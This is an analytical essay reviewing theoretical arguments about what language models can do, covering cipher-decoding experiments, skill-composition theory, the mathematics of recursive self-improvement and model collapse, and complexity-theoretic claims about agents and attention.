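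He responded similarly when the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude in November. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but credits much of it to Alpöge's guidance, the proof checker Lean and Lean's library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. He compares it to Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, which led to little outside chess, and expects slower progress in fields where no program can check the answers. His forecast about where the method will work is testable, but it is less helpful for understanding how the proof came about, since a checker and a library of known results don't by themselves explain where the new steps came from.

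### Which claims can be tested

The claim that models lack meaning can be tested only when someone adds a prediction about behaviour, as Bender and Koller did in their bear example. If meaning requires communicative intent, a model could answer every question correctly and still lack meaning.

The claim that models recombine stored text can be tested once someone specifies the size of the pieces. If the pieces are single words, the claim is true of every writer. If they are whole passages or question-and-answer pairs, the claim implies that models will fail on anything they haven't stored. The secret-code experiments of Agarwal and colleagues count strongly against this second version, because the test codes were new to the network.

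The third claim, that performance follows the statistics of the training data, yields numerical predictions. Marcus's version requires a clear boundary around the training data, which was easy to draw when the data were even numbers but is very hard to draw for trillions of tokens of internet text. A version that uses degrees of probability doesn't need this boundary.

### Likely and unlikely answers

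In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models would be more accurate when the task is common, when the correct answer is likely text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is likely text. They expected this even for tasks with only one correct answer, where probability should not matter.

One such task uses shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, including "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less likely version of each by replacing some words with improbable ones of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", then shuffled its words to make a very unlikely version. Decoding a letter takes the same step in all three versions. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on this and other tasks.

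| Task | What varied | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a 13-place shift | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Variant of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encode with a 13-place shift | Input | 21% | 11% |

The frequency of the task also affected how well GPT-4 decoded ciphers. The 13-place shift, which people often use online to hide spoilers, is about 60 times as common in internet text as the two-place shift. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" from the 13-place shift, but from the two-place shift it produced "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." It could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

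McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain the effect of likely answers. The best answer maximises P(input | answer) × P(answer). If a model knew the cipher perfectly, P(input | answer) would be zero for every wrong decoding, so it wouldn't matter how common each decoding was. Suppose instead that an imperfect model treats the coded text as 20 times as probable under the right word as under a wrong one. If the wrong word is 100 times as common in that context, it comes out five times as probable as the right one. If the model's knowledge improves enough to raise the 20 to 10,000, the right word comes out 100 times as probable as the wrong one.

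The effect should shrink as a model gets better at a task. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them. They asked for answers without encouraging a chain of thought, and chose tasks on which GPT-4 would make mistakes. They didn't compare the results with people, who also find meaningless sentences harder to copy or remember. But a person who decodes a shift cipher one letter at a time on paper would have little reason to do better with one shift than another.

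Writing out the steps helps but doesn't remove the effect. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode shift ciphers with a chain of thought, and its accuracy still ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. The original team then tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. It did much better, especially on rare variants of common tasks, but it was still more accurate on likely text and needed fewer tokens for it. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a different kind of test. Reasoning models clearly outperform earlier ones on simple problems, but their performance still fluctuates strongly when a problem is reworded without changing its difficulty.

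The o1 results date from 2024, so they don't show how large the effect is in the best models of late 2026. A model that always decodes correctly would show no difference in accuracy, but the number of tokens it needs could still differ.

### Skills in a random graph

The best-known mathematical argument against the claim that models only recombine stored text comes from Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal's *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). Arora and Goyal describe a graph that links each short text to the skills a reader needs to understand it. They assume that each text is produced by drawing k skills at random and writing something that requires all of them.

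Each text comes with questions that test whether a reader has understood it. The theory assumes that a model's errors on these questions fall at the same rate as its excess cross-entropy. Under a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the training data has roughly half the excess cross-entropy.

Suppose that every text needs five skills, all skills are equally common, and a model fails on 10% of texts. The average failure rate per skill is then also 10%, so at least 80% of skills must have failure rates of at most 50%. The random lines give a better guarantee, because they make it very unlikely that failures cluster around a few skills. If the model fails on a share θ of texts, and a share x of the lines from those texts leads to the worst-affected share α of skills, then with far more texts than skills, x almost certainly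 satisfies

k·θ·[x ln(x/α) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − α))] ≤ −θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ).

The left side measures how unlikely such a cluster is for a given set of failed texts, and the right side measures how many such sets there are. With θ = 0.1, k = 5 and α = 0.2, x is at most 0.73, so at least 80% of skills have failure rates of at most 36%. If the failure rate on texts halves to 5%, the 36% bound drops to 20%.

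Arora and Goyal extend this to groups of skills by joining texts together. A model that fails on 5% of texts fails on at most 10% of random pairs of texts. If each skill in one text is matched with a skill in the other, the same calculation gives failure rates of at most 36% for at least 80% of pairs of skills. The larger model therefore has the same guarantee for pairs of skills as the smaller one had for single skills. Halving the failure rate again gives the same guarantee for groups of four.

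A set of 1,000 skills contains 1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 / 120, or about 8.25 trillion, groups of five. With 100 topics, that makes 825 trillion combinations. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains 150 billion texts of 100 tokens each. If each text used five skills, the data could cover at most 0.018% of the combinations, so a model that handled most of them couldn't have stored an example of each. This limit depends on the number of skills per text. A text with ten skills contains 252 groups of five, which raises the maximum to 4.6%, and with 20 skills per text the data could in principle cover every combination.

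The assumptions are open to several objections. Nobody has a list of the skills that language requires, so nobody can draw the graph for real text or check that its lines are random. Real skills also depend on each other; for example, long division requires subtraction. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) accounts for this by arranging skills in layers, where advanced skills require simpler ones. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) instead assumes that a model learns each skill independently, and studies when the learned skills link up into one large cluster.

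A more basic objection is that a model could understand two joined texts without combining their skills, by dealing with each text separately. The theory also assumes that loss on new text keeps falling, which holds for text from the same source as the training data. It therefore doesn't cover the cases that concern Marcus, which come from outside that source.

### Skill-Mix

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can combine skills on demand. It picks k skills and a topic at random and asks for a short text on that topic that uses all the skills. For example, a model might have to write a few sentences about gardening that include a metaphor, a red herring and a syllogism. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, and the researchers concluded that it was probably combining skills in ways it had not seen in training.

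They used about 100 skills and 100 topics, which gives about 7.5 billion combinations of five skills and one topic. That is fewer than the 150 billion short texts in the example above, so their conclusion depends on how rare the skills are. If each skill appeared independently in one text in 20, and each topic in one in 100, a given combination would occur about 470 times in those texts. If each skill appeared in one text in 100 instead, the expected number of occurrences would be 0.15.

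*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) describes a more controlled test. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on texts that combined up to three skills, then tested them on combinations of up to five skills and on skills left out of the fine-tuning. The models improved in both cases. Their original training had already included all these skills, so the fine-tuning may partly have taught them how to handle this kind of request.

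These results are good evidence against the idea that models retrieve whole texts, but weaker evidence against the 2021 description of models as parrots, which allows new combinations of familiar pieces. A model can often satisfy a Skill-Mix request with a metaphor in one sentence and a syllogism in the next. Combining skills is harder when each step depends on the previous one, as in a proof, but rhetorical devices rarely depend on each other in this way.

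### Common ground with the formal accounts

Like McCoy and colleagues, the Bayesian theorists expect a model to favour answers that are common in its training data when the evidence in the prompt is weak. They add that strong evidence can override this preference.

The same research conflicts with the claim of Bender, Gebru and colleagues that a language model's text isn't grounded in "any model of the world". In the hidden-state task, a transformer received only symbols, yet its predictions almost exactly matched those of an observer who tracks the process that produces the symbols. Bender and Koller could reply that five artificial states are very different from a speaker's intentions. They could then keep their definition of meaning, but it would still be possible that training on form can teach a network about the process that produces it.

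Marcus claims that models never learn an algorithm. If he means that no suitable weights exist, the claim conflicts with complexity theory, because a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can carry out any efficient procedure. The claim has more support if he means that training doesn't find those weights. Small transformers failed to learn parity, although others did learn the hidden-state update.

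Complexity theory and *Embers of Autoregression* also differ on which tasks should be hard. A circuit that undoes a two-place shift is no larger than one that undoes a 13-place shift, so complexity theory gives no reason to expect GPT-4 to do worse on one than the other. The depth of the computation explains why a thousand swaps in a shell game should be harder to follow in one pass than ten, but the frequency of the words doesn't.

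## The argument that models can improve themselves without limit

People who expect runaway improvement could accept much of what the critics say about today's models. They argue that once AI can do AI research, each improved system could help build the next one.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

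A modern version of the argument requires only AI that can write training code, design experiments and interpret the results, not a machine that outperforms everyone at everything. A company with one such artificial researcher could run thousands of copies and use their discoveries to improve the system that does the next round of research. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others are investing heavily in systems that refine themselves. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which people only start the process and the model then gathers data, trains and evaluates itself, possibly surpassing human level.

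Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, treats the argument as a question about growth rates. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes 12 months. Whether the later ones come faster depends on how much harder each doubling is than the one before:

| Work needed for each doubling | Months taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|
| The same as the last one | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |
| Twice as much as the last one | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
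| Three times as much as the last one | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. No physical process can do that, so the work must eventually grow faster, and "without limit" can only mean "far beyond human ability". The argument therefore depends on how long progress stays in or near the first row. It also assumes that AI speeds up every part of research. If experiments that AI can't speed up take half of the time, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the pace.

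Three different loops are called self-improvement. In self-training, a model learns from its own text. In verified training, it learns only from outputs that have passed a check. In automated research, AI changes the method by which the next system learns. Only automated research matches Good's argument directly, because the other two don't change the method of improvement. Yang and colleagues' definition of self-improvement allows outside verifiers, so a theorem about pure self-training may not apply to a system they would call self-improving.

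### Training on one's own text

If a model trained on an unlimited amount of its own text and learned the frequencies in it exactly, it would not change, because those frequencies are already its own.

Real training uses a finite sample. Suppose one answer has a probability of 1% and the next model trains on 100 draws. The probability that none of the draws contains the answer is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In that case, a model that copies the frequencies in its sample will give the answer a probability of zero, and no later generation can produce it. In other samples the answer appears more than once and becomes more common, so its average share over many runs stays at 1%. If the loop continues for long enough, only one answer remains, and in about 1% of runs it will be the one that started at 1%.

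Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, calculates how fast variety disappears, where variety is the chance that two random draws differ. If each generation trains on N draws, expected variety shrinks by a fraction 1/N per generation. It halves after about 69 generations with 100 draws, and after about 693,000 with a million. If the sample starts at 100 draws and doubles every generation, the total loss is only about 2%, however long the loop runs. Real language models generalise from their samples instead of copying frequencies, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict its speed. Experiments have nonetheless found a similar loss of rare items, known as model collapse.

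Adding outside data changes the result. Suppose a share α of the training data in each round comes from the true source and the rest from the model. Without sampling errors, each round multiplies the gap between the model and the true source by 1 − α. With a constant share of 10%, about 35% of the gap remains after ten rounds. In the first version of his paper, from January, Zenil argued that collapse is inevitable if the outside share shrinks towards zero, as he expected it to in a system that becomes autonomous.

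The current version corrects this claim. The gap can close even if the outside share shrinks to zero, as long as the sum of the shares is infinite. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum, and after t rounds the gap is 1/(t + 1) of its original size. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and the gap never falls below half its original size.

The corrected condition leaves out sampling noise, which the January version included. If every round adds a random error of the same variance, a constant outside share α keeps the variance of the accumulated error at about 1/(2α) times the variance of a single round's error. The factor is 50 for a share of 1% and 500 for a share of 0.1%. A shrinking share is therefore safe only if the noise shrinks faster, for example because sample sizes grow.

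Zenil also disputes the claim that language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor, which gives shorter programs more weight. Cross-entropy training does not by itself favour short programs, which fits the earlier result that a model's prior comes from its training data.

To test the claim on real models, Zenil used 177,591 simple programs that generate sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. His reference predictor is a weighted mixture of these programs and a simple method that counts how often each digit has occurred. If the counting method has 10% of the weight, the mixture can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it on any sequence. All 26 language models tested, which had 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, exceeded that limit on their worst sequence of 24 digits. The best model fell 4.5 bits behind the counting method, and the worst fell 128 bits behind.

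These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 3.32-bit limit depends on giving the counting method a weight of 10%. A mixture that gave it a weight of 1/128 could fall 7 bits behind. Zenil followed six of the models over longer sequences. Three settled at a roughly constant distance behind the counting method, as such a mixture would, and the other three kept falling further behind. He accepts that a model might stay within a larger limit, and he restricts his findings to models that predict digits in this format.

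Zenil acknowledges that his paper gives no date or probability for artificial general intelligence. He also doesn't claim to show that every self-training system collapses, or that neural networks can't build and test explanations of their data. He argues that imitating its own output gives a model no direction in which to improve. This is convincing for pure self-training, but he exempts systems that test their code against a trusted benchmark, submit proofs to a sound checker or run experiments.

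In one of his experiments, a program had to work out which rule had produced a string of bits. It started with eight bits and added one in each of 14 rounds. When it added its own predictions, its accuracy on later bits stayed at 54%, close to chance. When it added randomly chosen true bits, its accuracy rose to 99%. In both cases its chosen rule fitted all the bits it had accepted, so fitting its own data didn't show that it was improving. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of checking predictions from the effect of supplying new data, because finding out whether a guess about a bit is right also reveals the bit.

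### Training on outputs that pass a check

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Verified training uses this difference. The model makes many attempts, a verifier picks out the good ones, and the model trains on those.

Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time. With 16 independent tries and a perfect checker, it finds a solution with probability 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%. If the model then learns to give only the passing answers, in the same relative frequencies as before, its success rate on that problem rises to 100%. If its initial success rate is 0%, it never produces a correct answer to learn from, however many times it tries. A rate of one in a million is almost as bad, because only about one in 62,500 batches of 16 tries contains a solution.

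Progress on easier problems might raise the success rate on harder ones, which would give the next round successes to learn from. How far this would continue depends on how the network generalises from its successes, which the arithmetic of filtering doesn't describe.

A model can also judge its own answers. Theorists call the effect of training on these judgements "sharpening", because it concentrates the model's probability on answers the model already rates highly. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. The most common answer in a large sample is then almost certainly the right one, and training on it could raise the success rate from 40% to nearly 100%. The model gains no new information, but it now needs only one try instead of many. If the right answer still had a probability of 40% but a single wrong answer had 45%,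 the same procedure would make the model wrong nearly every time.

The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. Kalai and colleagues proved that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, which is a reason to expect such a gap but doesn't guarantee one for any particular model. If a judge passes right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b, so it helps only if a is greater than b. For example, if 10% of the model's answers are right, a = 90% and b = 10%, the odds go from 1:9 to 1:1, so half of the answers that pass are right.

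A judge tends to make the same mistake whenever it sees the same answer, so further rounds may not raise the success rate to 90% and then 99%, as they would if its mistakes were independent each time. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are right, 2% are wrong but the judge always accepts them, and the judge rejects the rest. One round raises the success rate to 10/12, or 83%, and later rounds can't raise it further. Reinforcement learning can do worse, because moving all the probability to the wrong answers that the judge accepts doesn't lower the reward.

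The ceiling on self-improvement depends on the judge's consistent errors and on whether the model ever produces a good answer. A sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, so it sets no ceiling below what is provable. A program that tried every string in turn would eventually find a proof of every provable theorem, but the search would be impractically slow, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. Even a perfect checker can't check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant, and most tasks outside mathematics and programming have no perfect checker.

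### Research that changes the method

Automated research produces changes to the AI system itself, such as new training code, and needs a test to determine which changes to keep. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The result holds when programs can run for any length of time and a proposed program can include a copy of the test.

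The proof uses a simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0. A proposed replacement runs the test on itself, outputs 0 if the test accepts it, and outputs 1 if the test rejects it. The test therefore either accepts a program that is no better than the current one or rejects a real improvement. A classical theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

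Moser and colleagues note that this nearly restates Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can decide every case of a nontrivial question about what other programs compute. They extend the argument to a search that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and to random tests that may be wrong up to a third of the time. Keeping the test secret makes the bad proposal harder to write, but one still exists. The theorems don't apply to a test that consults a person.

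A test of proposed changes can easily meet one half of the requirement, either by rejecting everything, so that it never accepts a bad change, or by accepting everything, so that it never misses a good one. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after it has proved that the change is beneficial. With a sound proof system it never accepts a bad change, but Moser and colleagues show that any such machine misses infinitely many real improvements. To prove an improvement, it may have to prove that the current program would never succeed, however long it ran. The machine could still make infinitely many other improvements.

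A time limit removes the paradox. If the test runs a fixed number of proposals for at most T steps each, it can correctly find any that improve the time-limited score. The self-referring proposal no longer works because it can't run the whole test within its own time limit.

The time-limited score can rise while real ability falls. Suppose a program can solve all ten tasks in a benchmark, but too slowly to finish any within the limit. Each update makes the program fast enough at one of these slow tasks but unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve at any speed has fallen from 10 to 5. None of the updates was designed to trick the test. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

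Imperfect tests can still be good enough for steady progress, and Moser and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Engineers have improved computers for decades without a test that recognises every improvement. Suppose that 10% of proposed changes raise a system's ability by one point and the rest lower it by one point. A test that passes 80% of the good changes and 5% of the bad ones gives an average gain of 0.28 points per accepted change. But good proposals may become rarer as the easy ones run out, and if they fall below about 6% of all proposals, the changes that pass the same test will lower the system's ability on average.

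Better testing can compensate for this. If only 2% of proposed changes are good and each must pass two such tests, 84% of the accepted changes will be good, provided that the tests make independent mistakes. Two AI reviewers may not make independent mistakes. Zenil found that his 26 models departed from the reference programs in partly similar ways, especially within the same model family, though he calls this finding exploratory. A long run of improvement therefore needs tests that get better as good changes become rarer, and that don't share the errors of the system being tested.

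Zhang and colleagues propose another requirement, based on John von Neumann's work on machines that build machines. Von Neumann thought that machines below some level of complexity can only build simpler ones, while above that level each generation can be more complex than the last. By analogy, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model must be able to simulate and evaluate its own workings before it can keep improving by itself. They find no evidence that current models can fully simulate and evaluate themselves. A research system may not need this ability, since it can copy, change and test its own code and weights as it would any other program.

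### Whether processing can add information

People often cite the data processing inequality as proof that a model can't exceed its data. Suppose that a fair coin lands out of sight and a witness reports the result correctly 90% of the time. The report carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin, and nothing that anyone computes from the report alone can carry more. In general, if Y depends on the world W only through the data X, then

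I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X),

where I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning the other. In January, Zenil used this inequality to argue that self-training can't add to what a model knows about the world. He still accepts the inequality, but the current version of his paper concedes that it doesn't determine how much a learner with limited resources will get out of its data.

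In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual measures of information are misleading here because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would learn nothing from a chess program's analysis, because it could work out the best move in every position from the rules alone, but players with limited time can learn a great deal from it.

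Their alternative measure considers every program that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. From these it selects the program P with the smallest value of

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term, which Finzi and colleagues call "epiplexity", is the length of the program in bits. It measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. The second term, "time-bounded entropy", is the expected surprise of the data under the program's predictions, and it measures what still looks random to that observer.

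One theorem concerns pseudorandom generators, which are short programs that stretch a random seed into a much longer string. Suppose a generator turns 128 random bits into a million. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, so the string has at most 128 bits of Shannon entropy. If secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, the time-bounded entropy for an observer without the seed is close to a million bits. Computation has therefore increased the information in the string for this observer, but all the increase is apparent randomness, and the epiplexity stays close to constant.

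The evidence that computation can create learnable structure comes mainly from experiments. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Each cell is on or off, and a fixed rule sets its next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The models learned rule 15 quickly and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, they kept improving slowly throughout training, which indicates high epiplexity. The three rules are equally short and were applied the same number of times, so the amount of structure depends on which computation produces the data.

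AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, is the most familiar example of self-improvement. It learned chess by playing against itself, using only the rules and a short learning algorithm, and became better than any person without studying any human games. Its trained network stores megabytes of information about positions and strategy. An observer with unlimited computing power could derive all of this from the rules, but for anyone else the network is far more useful than the rules alone. This example is compatible with Zenil's position, because the rules of chess act as an outside verifier that decides who has won each game.

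Zenil also found a small effect of this kind. He tested how well several methods could predict the next 64 bits from the same 16. A small transformer trained only on those 16 bits was right 54% of the time, while a search through a large set of possible rules was right 75% of the time. The search could use patterns that the transformer missed, but it had the advantage of a ready-made set of rules that included the correct one.

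Epiplexity measures how much structure a model can learn, and Finzi and colleagues stress that this structure may be useless for a particular task. Computation also can't supply facts that leave no trace in the data. For example, AlphaZero could never learn the world champion's birthday by playing against itself. AI research suits a self-improving loop better than most sciences, because many of its experiments consist of training a model on a computer and measuring the result. A system that designs drugs also needs to learn how they act in a living body, and faster computers don't shorten clinical trials.

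## When a theorem about an idealised model applies to a real system

People who accept a theorem about the limits of language models as correct can still disagree about whether it applies to ChatGPT or Claude. Some hold that the model's limits carry over to everything built on it. They point out that an agent, a system in which a language model works through a task in many steps and operates other software, still relies on the model to choose each step and judge the results. Others hold that tools, verifiers and repeated calls make the system a different mathematical object, which a theorem about the model alone doesn't cover.

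Which side is right depends on what the model lacks:

| What the model lacks | Writing more tokens | Running code | Looking up facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential steps, as in tracking five cups | Helps | Helps | No effect |
| Computing time, as in multiplying large matrices | Helps | Helps a lot | No effect |
| Information, such as a stranger's birthday | No effect | No effect | Helps |
| A method that no program has, such as deciding whether every program halts | Limit remains | Limit remains | Limit remains |

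External memory also changes which formal model applies. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 256,000 can receive only finitely many different inputs. If it always picks the most likely token and drops the oldest text when the window is full, it must eventually return to an earlier input and then repeat itself forever. If the same model can read and write files, the files can serve as the tape of a Turing machine, and the network only has to apply the machine's rules.

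A tool helps only if the model uses it properly. If a model enters the wrong numbers into a calculator, it will get the wrong answer to its problem. This is a good reason to measure how often agents choose the right tool and input, but a theorem about the arithmetic a model can do in one pass doesn't predict that rate.

### Hallucination Stations

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) is the best-known attempt to extend a limit from the model to agents. Sikka and Sikka start from the computation a transformer does to choose one token. If the input has N tokens and the model represents each as d numbers, attention takes about N²·d operations, and they treat this as the operation count for the whole model.

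The number of operations doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. In one set of measurements, a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters always used 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt concerned renewable energy or algebra. N²·d leaves out nearly all of these operations. The model does about two operations per parameter for each token, and 2 × 3.2 billion × 17 is about 109 billion. The N² part dominates only for long inputs.

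The theorem in "Hallucination Stations" states that if a prompt of length N contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than N, a language model, or an agent that uses one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" in its response. The paper also counts a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by accident.

The proof cites the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965. The theorem implies that some yes-or-no problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n². One such problem is to work out what a given program answers when it runs on its own code for up to n³ steps, then give the opposite answer. A program that solved this in n² steps would, when given its own code, have to give the opposite of its own answer. This is another diagonal argument. Suzuki and colleagues warn that the practical implications of such theorems need careful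 discussion.

Sikka and Sikka add that one agent can't in general check another's work on such tasks, because checking would take at least as long. Their example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which they would do by comparing it with about 10^17 other routes.

The press presented the paper as proof of a limit on what agents can do. Wired's *The Math on AI Agents Doesn’t Add Up* asked when AI robots will run our lives and suggested the answer "How about never?" Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* described a "hard ceiling" that agents will never surpass. Vishal Sikka encouraged this reading by telling Wired that "there is no way they can be reliable".

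Sikka and Sikka are more careful in the paper's discussion, where they write that their work concerns individual language models and that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". They also mention composite systems and rigorous checking methods as ways to reduce the problem. The limit to individual models is hard to reconcile with the wording of their theorem, which includes agents, because an agent already calls its model many times.

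### Counting the work that an agent does

Part of the argument is sound. If a model must answer within a fixed number of tokens, its total work grows no faster than about N², so for some problems with cubic-time solutions, it must fail at some input lengths. This part doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture, unlike the argument about the five cups.

The argument fails for longer answers because the bound counts the work for only one token. Software usually stores its results for earlier tokens, so writing T tokens after a prompt of N tokens takes about (N + T)²·d operations. For n = 1,000, a cubic task takes a billion steps, and a transcript of 32,000 tokens involves about that many comparisons between tokens. Having enough operations doesn't guarantee that a model uses them well. But Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for every problem in P, some transformer can solve it by writing polynomially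 many tokens, so it can't be true that all language models fail on all cubic tasks.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, though they call this an intuition and plan to analyse it further. They argue that each reasoning step is subject to the same limit and may itself be too complex. That is true of some steps, but many long procedures break down into easy ones, as in the cups example. They also argue that models can't write enough tokens, which is a fair point about some tasks. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, too many to list in a window of a million tokens.

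Running code changes the count much more. A program of a few lines can print every move of the puzzle. To multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices stored in files, an agent has to write perhaps 50 tokens of code, and the processor then does a billion multiplications. Larger matrices don't require a longer program.

Several of Sikka and Sikka's examples fail even without tools. They claim that a model can't work out how many strings of k tokens a vocabulary of n tokens allows, because listing them takes too long. But the answer is n^k, and calculating it doesn't require listing the strings. Their matrix example overlooks the length of the prompt, N. Two n × n matrices take up at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than the n³ steps of the ordinary method. The bound therefore doesn't rule out multiplying matrices that are written out in the prompt.

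Checking can also take much less computation than they suppose. In 1977, Freivalds showed how to check a matrix product by multiplying both sides by a random vector of zeros and ones. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, this takes three million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. Twenty repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong product passing to less than one in a million. The route through 20 cities also requires far fewer than 10^17 comparisons. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the best algorithms for such problems take roughly 2^n steps. For 20 cities that is about a million steps, or a few hundred million with the smaller factors included, which an ordinary laptop can handle.

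Sikka and Sikka also list finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network among the tasks that need at least cubic time, and most experts would have agreed in 2025. Bill Gasarch reports in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic has since found an algorithm that takes about n^2.9995 steps for n points when the distances are whole numbers. The saving is tiny, but it shows that a task with a well-known cubic algorithm may not need cubic time.

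### The cost of attention

Other results about language models depend on the explicit assumption that certain problems have no fast algorithm. Standard attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song asked whether a much faster algorithm could produce almost the same outputs.

*Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) summarises Alman and Song's result that the time needed to compute attention depends on the size of the numbers in the query and key vectors. The result covers vectors whose dimension grows as log n, where n is the number of tokens. If the numbers stay well below √(log n), attention takes barely more than linear time. If they reach the order of √(log n), it takes nearly quadratic time, provided that the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture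 about a different problem, holds.

That hypothesis concerns logical formulas such as "(x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w)". In the problem 3-SAT, each bracket contains at most three variables or their negations, and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes the whole formula true. Trying every choice for v variables takes 2^v steps. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that a 1985 algorithm needs only about 1.618^v steps, which is still exponential.

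The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with v variables needs at least 2^(cv) steps, for some fixed c above zero. The strong version states that for every ε above zero, there is a clause length k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)v) steps.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both hypotheses with algorithms that their AI models had found. For any fixed bracket length, OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(C·v·log log v/√(log v)) steps, where C is a constant. The exponent grows more slowly than v, so for every positive c, the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cv) steps once v is large enough. According to Cook (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since published an elementary, self-contained, 18-page proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

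### Why attention did not become cheaper

The refutation did not produce a faster algorithm for attention, because the link between the two problems runs in only one direction. It passes through a third problem, orthogonal vectors. Given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, the task is to decide whether the lists contain a pair of vectors, one from each, with no position where both have a one. Checking all pairs takes about n² comparisons, and the orthogonal vectors conjecture states that no algorithm solves the problem in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero.

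A formula with 40 variables can be turned into such lists by splitting its variables in half. Each half has 2^20, or about a million, possible settings. Each setting becomes a vector with one position per bracket, which holds a zero if the setting makes that bracket true and a one if it doesn't. The formula has a solution exactly when some vector from one list and some vector from the other have no ones in the same position. An algorithm that took n^1.9 steps for n vectors would therefore solve formulas with v variables in about 2^(0.95v) steps, which the strong hypothesis rules out.

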